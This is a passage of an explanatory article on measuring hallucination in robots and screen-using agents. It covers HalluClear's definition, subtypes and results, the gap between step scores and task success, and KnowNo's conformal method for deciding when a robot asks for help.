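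A model can perceive a scene poorly and still choose the right action, although Chen and colleagues write that a weakness in perception, reasoning or action would inevitably lead to a wrong answer. In their results for the 100 driving questions, GPT-4V scored 0.75 for perception and 0.78 for action, so it must have chosen the right action at least three times without mentioning the key fact. With only a few actions to choose from, a model will sometimes be right by luck.

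### Agents that operate screens

*HalluClear*, the 2026 study of agents that use apps and web pages, goes further and builds the consequences of an action into its definition. An agent in state *s* hallucinates if it gives some action *a* a higher probability than the best available action *a\**, and *a* is worse by more than a tolerance δ:

π(*a* | *s*) > π(*a\** | *s*) and *Q*(*s*, *a\**) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) > δ

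Here π is the probability that the agent assigns to an action, and *Q* is the reward it can expect after taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Suppose the best button leads to success 90% of the time, and δ is 0.2. An agent is hallucinating if it prefers a button with a 50% success rate, but not if it prefers one with an 80% rate, which is within 0.2 of the best.

"Best" means the best choice given only what the agent can see, so not knowing about a setting that no screen has shown it doesn't count as a hallucination. This avoids the problem with the milk, since looking in the fridge may be the best choice even when nobody knows what is inside.

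Nobody can calculate *Q* for real apps, so people with the same limited view as the agent stand in for the best policy. The team sorted agents' failures into eight subtypes, four of perception and four of reasoning. Three of the examples below come from the study, and the rest are illustrations.

| Group | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | State of the screen | Treating a page that is still loading as ready |
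| Perception | Existence of an element | Clicking a back arrow that isn't on the screen |
| Perception | Attribute of an element | Taking a greyed-out button for an active one |
| Perception | Relation between elements | Meaning to click "Continue listening" but clicking an empty area |
| Reasoning | Instruction | Opening the settings when told to click the first slide |
| Reasoning | Context | Planning to scroll down and then scrolling up |
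| Reasoning | Logic | Deciding that an item is in the basket because it is in stock |
| Reasoning | Fact | Looking for a city's weather under the wrong country |

CHAIR could catch the back arrow, but it would miss the failed click on "Continue listening". That button exists and the agent meant to click it, but the coordinates were wrong, and a measure designed for sentences doesn't check coordinates.

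The team tested three agents, each with about 7 billion parameters, before and after extra training to describe the screen, relate it to the goal and check their decision. Vision-language models judged the replies after passing a qualifying test on cases labelled by experts. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave one of the experts' labels in 81% of cases. The table shows the percentage of each agent's replies that Gemini 3 Flash judged to contain hallucinations, and the agent's share of correct steps in the harder setting of GUI-Odyssey, a test in which agents use several phone apps.

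| Agent | Hallucinations before | Hallucinations after | Correct steps before | Correct steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5 | 25.0 | 47.6 | 54.0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5 | 21.3 | 49.0 | 58.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3 | 21.7 | 63.2 | 63.3 |

The hallucination rates don't show how often the agents fail in everyday use, because the team chose prompts that tend to cause errors. The rates also depend on the judge. With Seed-1.8 as the judge, GUI-Owl's rate before training was 39% instead of 54%.

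After training, UI-TARS's hallucination rate on this test fell by almost half, but its step accuracy did not improve. Partial versions of the training also lowered its hallucination rate, but made its step accuracy worse. These accuracy results were exceptions. The study compares four trained versions of each agent with the original on four tests of action. The hallucination rate fell in every comparison, and step accuracy rose in 45 of the 48.

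That is decent evidence that the two measures are correlated, but it doesn't show that fewer hallucinations caused the better steps. Some of the training examples came from the same two collections as the tests, so the agents may have become more familiar with this kind of task. The hallucination rate is also based on judgements of actions, so its link with correct steps is weak evidence about measures made for documents.

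### Nine good steps out of ten

A plan can fail completely even when most of its steps are correct. Suppose a wheeled robot has to deliver a letter to an office on the second floor. Step 5 of its ten-step plan is to take the lift, but the building has no lift. A checker that compares each step with the building finds that nine of the ten are possible, so the plan scores 0.9. The robot can't reach the office, so its score for task success is 0.

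The robot can also succeed when its plan has the same score of 0.9. If it notices that there is no lift and asks a passer-by to carry the letter upstairs, the letter arrives, even though the original plan still has one impossible step. The impossible step might also be one that the task doesn't need, such as greeting a receptionist who isn't there. The step score is the same in all these cases because it doesn't reflect which steps depend on others.

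Evaluators of text can often treat claims as separate. If one of ten claims in an encyclopedia entry is wrong, the reader still has nine true ones. But a proof with one false step may prove nothing, because its steps depend on each other, and the steps of a plan normally do too.

Step scores also overstate how likely an agent is to finish a long task. After training, UI-TARS got 88.8% of steps right on the easier setting of AndroidControl, another phone test, up from 66.9%. If steps were independent and the agent couldn't recover from errors, it would complete a ten-step task about 30% of the time, up from 2%. *HalluClear* doesn't report how often the agents complete whole tasks.

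### When a robot should ask for help

A robot that asks for help can succeed at a task it would probably have failed, so asking is worth more to it than answering "I don't know" is on most text benchmarks. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask. (This Ren is not the first author of the MASK benchmark.) KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one.

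Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The method works as follows:

1. Before using the robot, its developers collect *N* example situations and label the right action in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. For each example, they record 1 minus the probability that the language model gave to the right action. A high number means that the model did badly.
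3. They choose an acceptable failure rate ε, sort the *N* numbers from low to high, and take the one in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the threshold *q*. With *N* = 400 and ε = 0.15, this is number 341.
4. In a new situation, the model lists four possible actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.
5. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If one option is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

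If *q* is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.5 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which to use. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, it keeps only the plastic bowl and puts it in the microwave without asking.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right action with probability at least 1 − ε, here 85%. When it does, either that action is the only option or the person picks it, so the robot makes the right choice in at least 85% of situations. This guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples, even if the model's probabilities are poor. The team used a slightly stricter threshold to make it hold, with 99% confidence, for the particular 400 examples collected.

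A robot needs help more often when its language model gives poor probabilities. In one comparison, both PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 met the 85% target, but the robot needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

The main assumption is that new situations come from the same distribution as the examples. A robot whose examples all came from tidy kitchens has no guarantee in a cluttered one. If no example contained an impossible task, the guarantee wouldn't cover the missing washing machine either. The method also assumes that people answer correctly, that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and that the robot can carry out the action it chooses.

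That last assumption explains much of the difference between how often the plan is right and how often the robot completes the task. In trials with a real kitchen robot and a target of 85%, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed the task only 76% of the time, so the planning score would have overstated its performance by 11 points. Without help, the figures were 62% and 51%.

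The guarantee is also an average over situations, so if one in ten involved a metal bowl, the robot could put the bowl in the microwave every time and still meet its 85% target. A guarantee against fires would require calibrating the robot separately on dangerous situations, with a much smaller ε.

For longer tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the whole sequence, using the lowest probability the model gives to the right action at any step. Separate guarantees for each step would combine into a much weaker guarantee for the whole task. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food, the arm succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, against a whole-task target of 75%. But it asked a person for help at least once in 92% of the trials.

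*LBAP* (2024), a follow-up to KnowNo, describes KnowNo as mainly a way to evaluate requests for help, with a basic method attached. LBAP adds a check on whether each action is feasible, to bring the model's confidence closer to the real chance of success. Such a check could catch the missing lift before the robot sets off.

### Text and action measures side by side

The table compares typical text measures with the measures for robots and agents.

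| | Text measures | Action measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A source text or established facts | The scene or screen, what the agent can do, safety limits and the final result |
| Unit scored | A claim or a whole answer | An object, a state, a step or a whole task |
| Cost of an error | Usually the same for every claim | The same for every object in HEAL; lost reward in HalluClear's definition; possibly the whole task when scoring by success |
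| Recovery | A later correction usually leaves the false claim in the count | Task success gives full credit for recovery, while step scores give little or none |
| Asking for help | Usually scored as no answer, with zero points or a small advantage over a wrong answer | In KnowNo, a success if the right action follows, with the number of requests reported separately |

Neither column is better in every row. Task success doesn't distinguish a safe failure from a dangerous one or show what went wrong. Object and step scores can show what went wrong. For example, a developer who sees that a planner keeps naming washing machines that aren't there knows what to fix.

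The wider definition of hallucination for decision-making could cover most of the right-hand column, and the five-type taxonomy of agent errors could help explain why a delivery failed. Even with both, an evaluation would still need to record whether the letter arrived.

### Testing whether text scores predict success

Someone who chooses a model for a robot may have only its text scores to go on, so it would be useful to know how well they predict task success. HEAL can't settle this because it stops at the goals and never carries them out, and HalluClear measures single steps. A direct test would compare text scores and completed tasks for the same models:

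1. Take at least 20 models and connect each one to the same robot software, so that only the model differs.
2. Measure each model's factuality and its faithfulness to documents, and use CHAIR and POPE to test how well it describes the scenes that the robot will work in.
3. Give every model the same few hundred tasks in those scenes. Make some of them impossible, as in HEAL, and let the robot ask for help.
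4. Record completed tasks, safety violations, recoveries and requests for help.
5. Check whether the text scores improve predictions for models that were not used to fit them.

The last step needs a comparison with a general measure of ability. Stronger models tend to do better at many things, so faithfulness to documents might correlate with task success only because both reflect general ability. The text scores would be useful to a buyer if they improved predictions of task success beyond what a general test allows.

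A second experiment could test whether hallucinated objects cause failures. The evaluator would add one absent object to the scene description in a random half of the trials and compare success rates. An imaginary vase would probably make no difference to a robot doing the laundry, while an imaginary washing machine would ruin the task. If so, an average hallucination rate would predict success poorly, even though some hallucinations cause failure. A better score would then count only the invented objects that the plan depends on.
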